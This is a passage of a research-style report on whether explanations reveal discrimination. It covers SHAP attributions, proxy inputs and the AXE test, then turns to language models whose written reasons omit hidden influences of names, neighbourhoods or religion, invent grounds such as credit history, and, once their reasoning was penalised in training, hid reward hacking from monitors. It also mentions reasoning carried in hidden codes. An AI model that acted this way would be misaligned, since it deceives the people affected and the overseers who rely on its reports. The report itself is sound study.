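| Group B and postcode 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second row differs, because the two versions draw the postcode from different groups. The independent version draws it at random from the whole town, where half the people live in postcode 1. The other version draws it from group B, where only 20% live in postcode 1.

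In the lines below, which average over the two possible orders, the first round bracket is the effect of adding the input first, and the second is the effect of adding it after the other one. With inputs varied independently,

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.5)+(0-0)\bigr]=0$$

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0.5)+(0-0.5)\bigr]=-0.5$$

With correlations respected,

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.2-0.5)+(0-0)\bigr]=-0.15$$

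$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0.5)+(0-0.2)\bigr]=-0.35$$

Both answers are correct, as with other disagreements between methods. The first shows which inputs the lender's rule uses. The lender would still refuse the applicant if her group changed and her postcode did not. The second shows how much an observer can learn from each fact about the likely result. Learning that someone belongs to group B lowers their expected chance of approval by 30 points, and SHAP assigns half of this drop to group because the information is redundant once the postcode is known.

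Neither number measures discrimination. A reader may take the 0 as proof that the lender is fair. The −0.15 suggests a problem, but it could mislead the applicant into thinking that the lender used her group. Approved members of group B also get −0.15 for group. The figure would also be the same if the lender used repayment history instead of postcode, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B had a good repayment history. If the lender leaves group out of the data, ordinary SHAP software gives no value for it, and the letter mentions only the postcode.

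### Direct use, proxies and unequal outcomes

A model uses a trait directly if changing only that trait can change its output. A single explanation can reveal this. If a counterfactual shows that a woman who was denied a loan would have received it had only her sex been different, the model used sex. A nonzero share for sex from the independent version of SHAP also shows this, if the software computed the share accurately.

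A model can use group directly even when SHAP gives group a share of zero. Suppose half of each group has a low income. Members of group A score 50 whatever their income. Members of group B score 40 with a low income and 80 with a high one, so the average score across the town is 55. A member of group B with a low income loses 10 points because of her group. But adding group first raises her expected score from 55 to 60, and adding it after income lowers it from 45 to 40. The two effects cancel out, so SHAP gives her group a share of 0 and her income a share of −15. Anyone who can run the model could find this 10-point loss by changing only her group.

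An explanation can include a proxy for a trait such as race, but the reader has to recognise it, which is harder when many inputs each carry a little information about the trait. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, checked four datasets on income, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. In all four, a classifier could predict people's sex or race from the other inputs better than chance.

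An explanation of one decision can't show that outcomes are unequal between groups, and whether unequal outcomes are unjustified depends on further facts. Statistical parity, one common standard of fairness, requires equal approval rates, and the postcode lender fails it by 60 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. If everyone in postcode 1 would repay and nobody in postcode 2 would, the lender approves every good borrower in both groups and meets this standard. If repayment is unrelated to postcode, the lender approves 80% of the good borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B, and fails it. A refused applicant gets the same explanation in both cases, so the explanation can't show whether the lender meets the standard.

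### Whether explanations can rule out discrimination in law

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, argue that post hoc methods cannot guarantee insights that satisfy the definitions in EU non-discrimination law, because they only approximate the model's logic. They accept that the methods are useful in many cases, but not as the only guarantee of fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions. They also consider the law inadequate for decisions made by algorithms.

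Post hoc explanations can fall short under both legal definitions of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. An attribution of zero for the trait does not rule this out, since the explanation may be unfaithful or the trait's effects may have cancelled out. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the postcode lender's model would omit the approval rates needed to show a disadvantage and the lender's justification for the rule.

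Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, call post hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same process to every group. They argue that the influence of a protected trait is a causal question, and that one cannot answer it from observed data without assumptions about what causes what.

Vale and colleagues object to relying on explanations alone to show that there is no discrimination. One reply is that courts rarely have guarantees of any kind. Under EU law, for example, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then disprove it. A letter that cites a postcode could be one of those facts. This is a reason to use explanations to find discrimination, but it doesn't answer the objection.

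### Comparing explanations between groups

A stronger reply is that an auditor can collect explanations of many decisions and compare the groups. With the independent version of SHAP, the average share for postcode is +0.3 in group A and −0.3 in group B. The difference of 0.6 equals the gap in approval rates, because each person's shares add up to the difference between their output and a baseline that is the same for everyone.

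*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a similar result on real data. It measured how far proxies for a protected trait moved the model's score for each person. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the proxies raised the scores of the privileged sex by 7.49 points on average and lowered those of the disadvantaged sex by 7.95, a gap of 15.44 points. This was in line with the 17 percentage point gap in favourable decisions. The paper's figures imply that about 18% of one sex received a favourable decision and about 1.4% of the other. A model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, also had a large gap between racial groups and showed the same pattern.

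The paper treats this match as evidence that the individual explanations are faithful, but the evidence is weak because explanations that identified the wrong proxy could produce the same averages. Both audited models had severe disparities, so the comparison doesn't show how the method performs on a fair model. An auditor who knows each person's group and decision can calculate approval rates without explanations, though the explanations can suggest which inputs produce the gap between groups.

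Explanations might also reveal unequal treatment even when approval rates are equal. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes how to look for such differences by training a second classifier to guess people's group from the explanations of the model's decisions about them. If the classifier succeeds, the model may be using different reasoning for different groups.

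If a classifier can predict people's group from their explanations, that doesn't prove the model applies different rules to different groups. In the postcode lender example, a classifier that sees only the shares for postcode can guess that everyone with +0.5 belongs to group A and everyone with −0.5 to group B, and it will be right 80% of the time. The lender applies the same rule to everybody, but the explanations differ because the groups live in different places.

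Popoola and Sheppard avoid this problem by comparing only people who are alike in the ways that matter to the task. They require the explanation $E(X)$ to have the same distribution in both groups once the relevant inputs are fixed:

$$P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x_{\text{rel}},A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x_{\text{rel}},A=b\bigr)$$

$X_{\text{rel}}$ stands for the relevant inputs and $A$ for the protected trait, with $a$ and $b$ as two of its values. If postcode counts as relevant, the lender passes this test with the independent version of SHAP, because everyone in postcode 2 gets the same explanation. It fails with the version that respects correlations, because group A gets +0.15 for group membership and group B gets −0.15. If postcode doesn't count as relevant, the lender fails with both versions. So before running the test, somebody must decide whether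 a lender may legitimately use postcodes, which is usually the point in dispute.

A model's explanations can also change without its fairness changing. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports that an intervention on a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases consistently changed the explanations but not the disparity between groups. In this setting, faithfulness could not have served as a proxy for fairness. The result is limited because the paper inferred people's groups from keywords in the court documents and tested no intervention that made the model fairer.

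### Less faithful explanations for some groups

Explanations may also work better for some groups than for others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant inputs such as the name of the hospital. Suppose the explanations correctly show this for men but wrongly cite fever and heart rate for women. Doctors will then distrust the model only when the patient is a man, and more women will receive a wrong diagnosis.

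Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often LIME's simple models gave the same answer as the complex model. This table shows the gap between groups in percentage points. For race among law students, which had five groups, the figure is the average gap between pairs of groups.

| Prediction | Groups | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 |
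| Law student passes the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The gaps were largest for neural networks on the first two tasks. For the worst-served racial group of law students, the explanations' agreement with the neural network was 21.4 points below the average for all students. A developer who looked only at the overall figure, which was above 85% for every model, would have missed this gap. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

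SHAP had no gap when it used every input, but this shows only that its shares add up correctly, not that each share is equally informative for everyone. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs. A bank's letter that gives two reasons is closer to this limited version.

They also proved how such errors can distort the apparent fairness of a model. Let $\bar f_A$ be the complex model's average output for group A, and $\bar g_A$ the simple model's. Then

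$$(\bar g_A-\bar g_B)-(\bar f_A-\bar f_B)=(\bar g_A-\bar f_A)-(\bar g_B-\bar f_B)$$

The left side is the error in the simple model's gap between the groups, and the right side is the difference between its average errors for each group. If a simple model of the postcode lender approved 70% of group A and 30% of group B, its average errors would be −10 and +10 points, and its gap would be 40 points instead of 60.

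Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an explanation can get the gap between groups right and still be wrong about many individuals. For the neural network that predicted income, LIME's average errors for the two sexes differed by only 0.8 points, despite the 20.6-point gap in agreement. An auditor comparing group averages might have missed that members of one sex were much more likely to get an explanation that didn't match the model's decision.

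Making a model fairer only partly solves the problem. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the neural network for law students to reduce the gap between races, and then compared its predictions with those of a decision tree that imitated it. The average difference between races in how often the two agreed fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the difference measured by AUC rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. Training LIME with more weight on its mistakes reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

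How common such gaps are depends on the data and the measure. Dai and colleagues tested 162 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and measure of quality, using data on German loan applicants, students and criminal defendants. They found a statistically significant gap in 30 of them (18.5%), though chance alone could account for about eight. The rate was higher, 11 out of 36, on a test of faithfulness that adds noise to the inputs an explanation ranks as unimportant and checks whether the model's output changes. Most combinations showed no statistically significant gap, which suggests that the largest figures from Balagopalan and colleagues may not be typical.

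*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of texts about men and women for five language models, mostly using pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". It found significant gaps in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations, and in 54.8% the gap was also considerable. The gaps persisted when two of the models were trained from scratch on perfectly balanced data. However, in two of the four datasets the task was to identify gender itself, which lenders and hospitals don't need a model to do. On the COMPAS data, where gender mattered less, the usual tests of faithfulness still showed gaps in 63% of runs, but gentler versions of those tests showed them in fewer than 40%.

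Some of the causes lie in the data. In simulations, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found larger gaps when the groups differed more in their inputs or in how those inputs related to the outcome, and when relevant inputs were missing. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models.

These studies did not include people making decisions with the unequal explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and estimated that such gaps could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions a year among 60,000 American applicants. But they based the simulated officer's reaction to explanations on experiments with a different task, so the number is only illustrative.

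### When a language model writes the letter

Lenders may use a language model to turn SHAP's numbers into a readable letter, and this step can also introduce unequal errors. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this on 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education. The models that made the predictions did not use protected traits. Five language models then wrote explanations from each person's profile and the three inputs with the largest SHAP shares.

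The most common error was citing something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of an input's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini, a small and much older model. In the loan data, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly.

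Such errors can affect groups unequally even if the language model ignores the trait. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters. Because 53% of the women and 26% of the men had that much experience, the model gave the correct direction for the most important input for 37% of women and 70% of men. Years of experience acted as a proxy for gender in the explanations, just as a postcode can act as a proxy in a decision. A woman who received such a letter might try to change something that had counted in her favour.

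Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models, showed no such gap in faithfulness. But when Claude knew the race of law school applicants, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. These statements took up space in letters limited to 250 words, and the letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important inputs, compared with 28.0% when Claude did not know their race.

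Hiding protected traits from the language model mostly removed problems of this second kind, but not the errors about experience. In one case it also lowered accuracy. GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of the facts about female employees correctly when given their sex and age, but 84.2% without them.

A letter can also report discrimination that didn't happen. When GPT-4o mini had information that a student was in poor health, it sometimes wrote that this had affected the prediction, although its instructions stated that the predictive model had not used health. The student could then wrongly accuse the school of discrimination.

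### The AXE test

Researchers have built models that discriminate but whose standard explanations looked innocuous. An auditor therefore needs a way to check whether an explanation identifies the inputs that matter to the model's output. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AXE test, which scores an explanation by how well its highest-ranked inputs predict that output.

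For each person, AXE takes the $n$ inputs with the largest attributions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. It looks through the dataset for the $k$ people who are most similar on those inputs alone, and uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the person in question. The score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{AXE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_i=f(x_i)\bigr]$$

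Here $N$ is the number of people, $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for person $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction from the neighbours. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has two inputs and answers "yes" whenever the first is positive. If an explanation names the first input, a person's neighbours all get the same answer as that person, and the score is close to 1. If it names the second, about half the neighbours get each answer, and the score is close to 0.5.

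They also used AXE to score the diabetes patient's four conflicting explanations, using the top four inputs and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. One patient is a small sample for ranking the methods. AXE also ignores signs, so it can't settle whether the patient's body mass index raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that decided by race or sex alone. The models were trained on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants and crime in American communities. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, some naming the protected trait as most important and others naming an irrelevant input. AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765. It ranked the correct explanation above the false ones for all ten models, a reported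 detection rate of 100%. Two older measures, which change some inputs and record how far the output moves, together failed half the time.

The result is impressive, but an auditor would face a harder task. The researchers already knew which explanation was right and only had to check whether it scored highest. A false explanation can score above 0.75, so a high score alone is weak evidence. The auditor would have to include the protected trait among the candidate explanations and compare their scores.

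Correlated inputs narrow the difference between those scores. In the postcode example, suppose the lender secretly switches to approving all of group A and nobody else. An explanation naming group would score 1. One naming postcode would score 0.8 with enough neighbours, because 80% of the people in postcode 1 belong to group A and 80% of those in postcode 2 belong to group B. If 99% of group A and 1% of group B lived in postcode 1, the false explanation would score 0.99. With complete segregation, the two explanations would tie. Several weaker proxies could together have the same effect if the auditor scored the top three or four inputs instead of the top one. Rawal and colleagues tested models that used only the protected trait, and they don't report how AXE performs as that trait's correlation with other inputs grows.

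A high AXE score also doesn't show that a model is fair, even when the explanation is faithful. The original lender decides by postcode, so AXE correctly gives postcode a perfect score and group 0.8. The lender's approval rates are still 80% and 20%.

Rawal and colleagues (2026) write that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but this is doubtful for a model that uses them only occasionally. Suppose a lender's model refuses the 45% of applicants with the lowest incomes and approves the 45% with the highest. In the middle 10%, where incomes are about the same, it approves group A and refuses group B. If the groups have similar incomes overall, 5% of all applicants are refused solely because of their group. An explanation that always names income would score about 0.95, since it fails only for half of the middle band, and one that always names group would score about 0.55.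 An auditor who chose the higher-scoring explanation would conclude that the lender decides by income. Running the model on the middle applicants with their group changed would show that group determines the decision for them.

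## Language models that explain their own decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues used language models only to put another model's SHAP values into words. A lender can also give a language model the whole application and ask it for both a decision and the reasons. The model that refuses the loan then also writes the explanation in the letter, without a table of attributions to base it on.

SHAP calculates feature attributions from a model's outputs using a fixed formula, so they depend on how the model behaves, even if people misread them. A language model, by contrast, explains a loan refusal the same way it writes any other text, piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. No step in this procedure compares the stated reasons with the computation that produced the decision.

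### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. Only an explanation requested after the answer is strictly post hoc.

Let $x$ be the application, $r$ the written reasoning, $y$ the decision and $e$ an explanation requested afterwards. A model that reasons first generates

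$$r\sim P(r\mid x),\qquad y\sim P(y\mid x,r)$$

and a model that explains itself afterwards generates

$$y\sim P(y\mid x),\qquad e\sim P(e\mid x,y)$$

The reasoning $r$ can influence the decision because the model processes it before answering, whereas the explanation $e$ comes too late to do so. But the decision $y$ also depends directly on the input $x$, so the applicant's name could affect the decision without passing through the reasoning. The name could also make the reasoning favour refusal without being mentioned in it.

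Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may still be a rationalisation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites evidence that models can reach an answer before they generate any reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes two other ways reasoning can be unfaithful: the text may help the model compute without describing the computation, or it may carry information in a hidden code.

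A model's reasoning can also influence its answer without the model acknowledging it later. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning that told it to omit an expected item, such as Einstein, from its answer. Some insertions gave a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted Einstein's name, while others declared a hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the insertions changed the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this. A bank that discards the reasoning and asks for an explanation afterwards could lose the better evidence of how the model reached its decision.

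### Hints that models follow without mentioning

The standard test of faithfulness introduces something that should influence the model's answer and checks whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added text to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text shifted the models' answers significantly, but the models did not mention it in their reasoning. If the favoured answer is wrong, accuracy falls, and the reader sees only an argument for the wrong answer.

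Turpin and colleagues also tested models for social bias. Each question asked the model to choose between two people without giving enough information to decide. The researchers added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, and the models used it to justify choices based on stereotypes.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) reused 30 of these questions and found that explanations can also omit a well-meant influence on the answer. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The question was still just as ambiguous,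 so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the cautious answer, probably because of safety training.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that they did so 1–20% of the time. The same paper describes a 2026 test by Young of 12 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

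These percentages do not show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. The tests used different models, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that results depend on the program that classifies the reasoning. For example, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) instructs its classifier to distinguish reasoning that only mentions a hint from reasoning in which at least one step relies on it. A test that accepts any mention will give a higher score than one that requires reliance.

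*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might prompt a model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes investigating this by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to see how each sentence changes the likely answers. This can show whether a hint caused one glaring error or a slight bias that built up along the way. For a refused applicant, though, the omission matters in either case. If their name prompted the model to look harder for problems, a letter that lists only the problems leaves out why they were refused and someone else was not.

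Developers publish too little to establish how faithfully their current models explain their own decisions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from November 2026, reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Outside researchers have tested 18 frontier models with a single method, so models can be compared.

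### When a name or a neighbourhood changes the decision

Tests that change only a protected trait are more relevant to lenders and employers. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. The researchers then swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, who had become the woman, 70% of the time, although it would still have preferred the 26-year-old if its explanations had been faithful. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

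Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar test on real résumés in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the candidates' names to signal race and sex, and added details such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under some of these conditions, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black candidates and women for interview 10–11% more often than White candidates and men. For 63 résumés, changing the name reversed the decision, but the model's reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. The prompts had warned the model against bias, which may have discouraged it from mentioning these traits.

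The researchers also reduced the bias without changing the prompt. In four open models, they found patterns of internal activity that correspond to race and gender and set them to a neutral value. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that those models had been using race and gender, regardless of their explanations.

Both studies tested for traits that the researchers had chosen. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search and applied it to hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might matter. Another writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it, and the model under test decides on both. If $n_+$ applications succeed only with the feature, $n_-$ succeed only without it, and $N$ is the number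 of applications, the effect is

$$\Delta=\frac{n_+-n_-}{N}$$

A model may give different answers to the same text, but these random flips should occur about equally in both directions, so the subtraction should cancel them out. The researchers reported a feature as a hidden influence if its effect was statistically significant and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

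At least one such influence affected loan decisions in each of the seven models, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. For one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, it gave two explanations that would each have seemed reasonable alone: the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem in one and was outweighed by the applicant's strengths in the other.

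The hidden effects of sex and race always favoured women and minorities, but other features could disadvantage minority applicants. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points, and English proficiency can be a proxy for ethnicity. The method can only test features that a language model suggests, and its rewritten applications may differ in unintended ways. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the biases, so a model may still be biased even if the method finds nothing.

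Language models do not always favour women, either. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 résumés to five models and asked them to estimate a salary and write a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. These versions also described the candidates in more stereotypically masculine words, so the researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three out of four models. These cues rarely had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the recommendation made the candidate sound. An employer who checked only the recommendations for gender differences could therefore miss the gap in estimated pay.

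### Mortgage refusals with different reasons

Sometimes the stated reasons change but still don't reveal the cause. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models two versions of each of 8,373 American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other replaced it with a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both.

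Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The models had to choose their reasons from nine standard codes. When a model refused both versions, it often gave different reasons for them. These are some of the clearer cases:

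| Stated reason | Model | Neighbourhood | Cited for minority version | Cited for White version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Other | Mistral-7B | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

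The prompt contained no information about credit history, so the models made up that reason. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found almost no difference between them. But it was far more likely to give applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York a reason they could neither act on nor dispute.

None of the nine codes covers the neighbourhood, so even a model that reported its reasons faithfully could have cited it only as "other". Telling the models to be fair did not solve the problem. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the model then began citing credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods.

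The gaps may differ in size in real lending. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents and left out facts that underwriters normally have, such as credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also used a format the models had not been trained on. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones.

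### Medical decisions

Matton and colleagues also tested explanations of answers to medical exam questions. They removed one fact $C$ from the description of a patient and measured how far the model's answers shifted:

$$\text{effect}(C)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{-C})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $P(Y\mid x)$ is how often the model gives each answer to the full question, and $x_{-C}$ is the question without the fact. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the answers stay the same and grows the more they change. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often the explanations present them as influential. A score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence.

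On 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The margins of error were wide, and these models are now old. One question was about the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect (0.07), so a doctor checking the explanation would have focused on the wrong fact.

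*Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* describes how Docus AI, a consumer product, assessed a man and a woman with the same signs of a serious heart condition but no chest pressure. It wrote matching explanations, each adapted to the patient's sex, but gave the woman a lower probability of having the condition, even though doctors associate this pattern of symptoms more with women. The researchers reported only this one test case and could not examine how the product works.

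### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without affecting accuracy. Penalizing the reasoning itself may reduce faithfulness more.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied such a penalty. Google meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, but the penalty also covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Open discussion of reward hacking, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in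 the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common ($1.26\times36.4/11.2\approx4.1$), while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Someone monitoring the terms would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

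Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to training signals in about 8% of training episodes. A lender could do the same deliberately, with good intentions, by penalizing a model for mentioning race in its reasoning. The model might then stop mentioning race while its decisions still depended on it.

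### When written reasoning is informative

Many researchers think the case against written reasoning has gone too far. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list the field's move away from beliefs such as "chain of thought is often unfaithful" among the achievements of their safety team at Google DeepMind. The main argument, which Arcuschin and colleagues attribute to Emmons and colleagues (2025), is that reasoning serves different purposes in different tasks. When a task is easy, the model can reach an answer without writing anything down, so the text may be a rationalisation. But if the task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the text is part of the computation, and a reader can see much of what the model is doing.

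This is a good argument for monitoring a model that is planning a long piece of work, but it applies less to hiring and credit decisions. Karvonen and Marks point out that a model can easily screen a résumé without step-by-step reasoning and then produce a plausible justification.

Even reasoning that a model needs to write out can omit something that affects its decision. For example, a model may need to write out the calculation showing that an applicant with a monthly income of £4,000 and monthly debt payments of £1,500 has a debt-to-income ratio of 37.5%. The reader can check that calculation, but the model must then judge whether 37.5% is too high, and the applicant's name could affect that judgement without appearing in the reasoning. Claude's two views of the same ratio in the religion example fit this pattern.

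Reasoning on easier tasks can still expose a flaw. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented the racial mix of patients for 89% of the medical conditions tested, and its reasoning explicitly described a disease as "more prevalent in" a certain group. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned one race-related feature, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's responses often described such features as irrelevant to a loan, and the researchers counted this as a mention. A model could therefore pass their test for hidden influences even if its responses falsely denied that a feature mattered.

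Writing out the reasoning may also improve the decisions. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three models on 286 cases, each in eight versions that varied the patient's race and sex. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, none of the comparisons showed a significant difference, though smaller gaps may have remained. Karvonen and Marks saw a racial gap disappear in the same way, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

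A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning appears in writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If models can do more of their work this way, they will need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks.

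## How people act on explanations of flawed models

A doctor can overrule a model's diagnosis, and a loan officer can approve an applicant the model would reject. The EU's AI Act requires such human oversight for high-risk systems. Explanations should help these people recognize bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on an AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

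### A randomised study of 457 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues ran the most direct test in medicine, published in JAMA in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports that the first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

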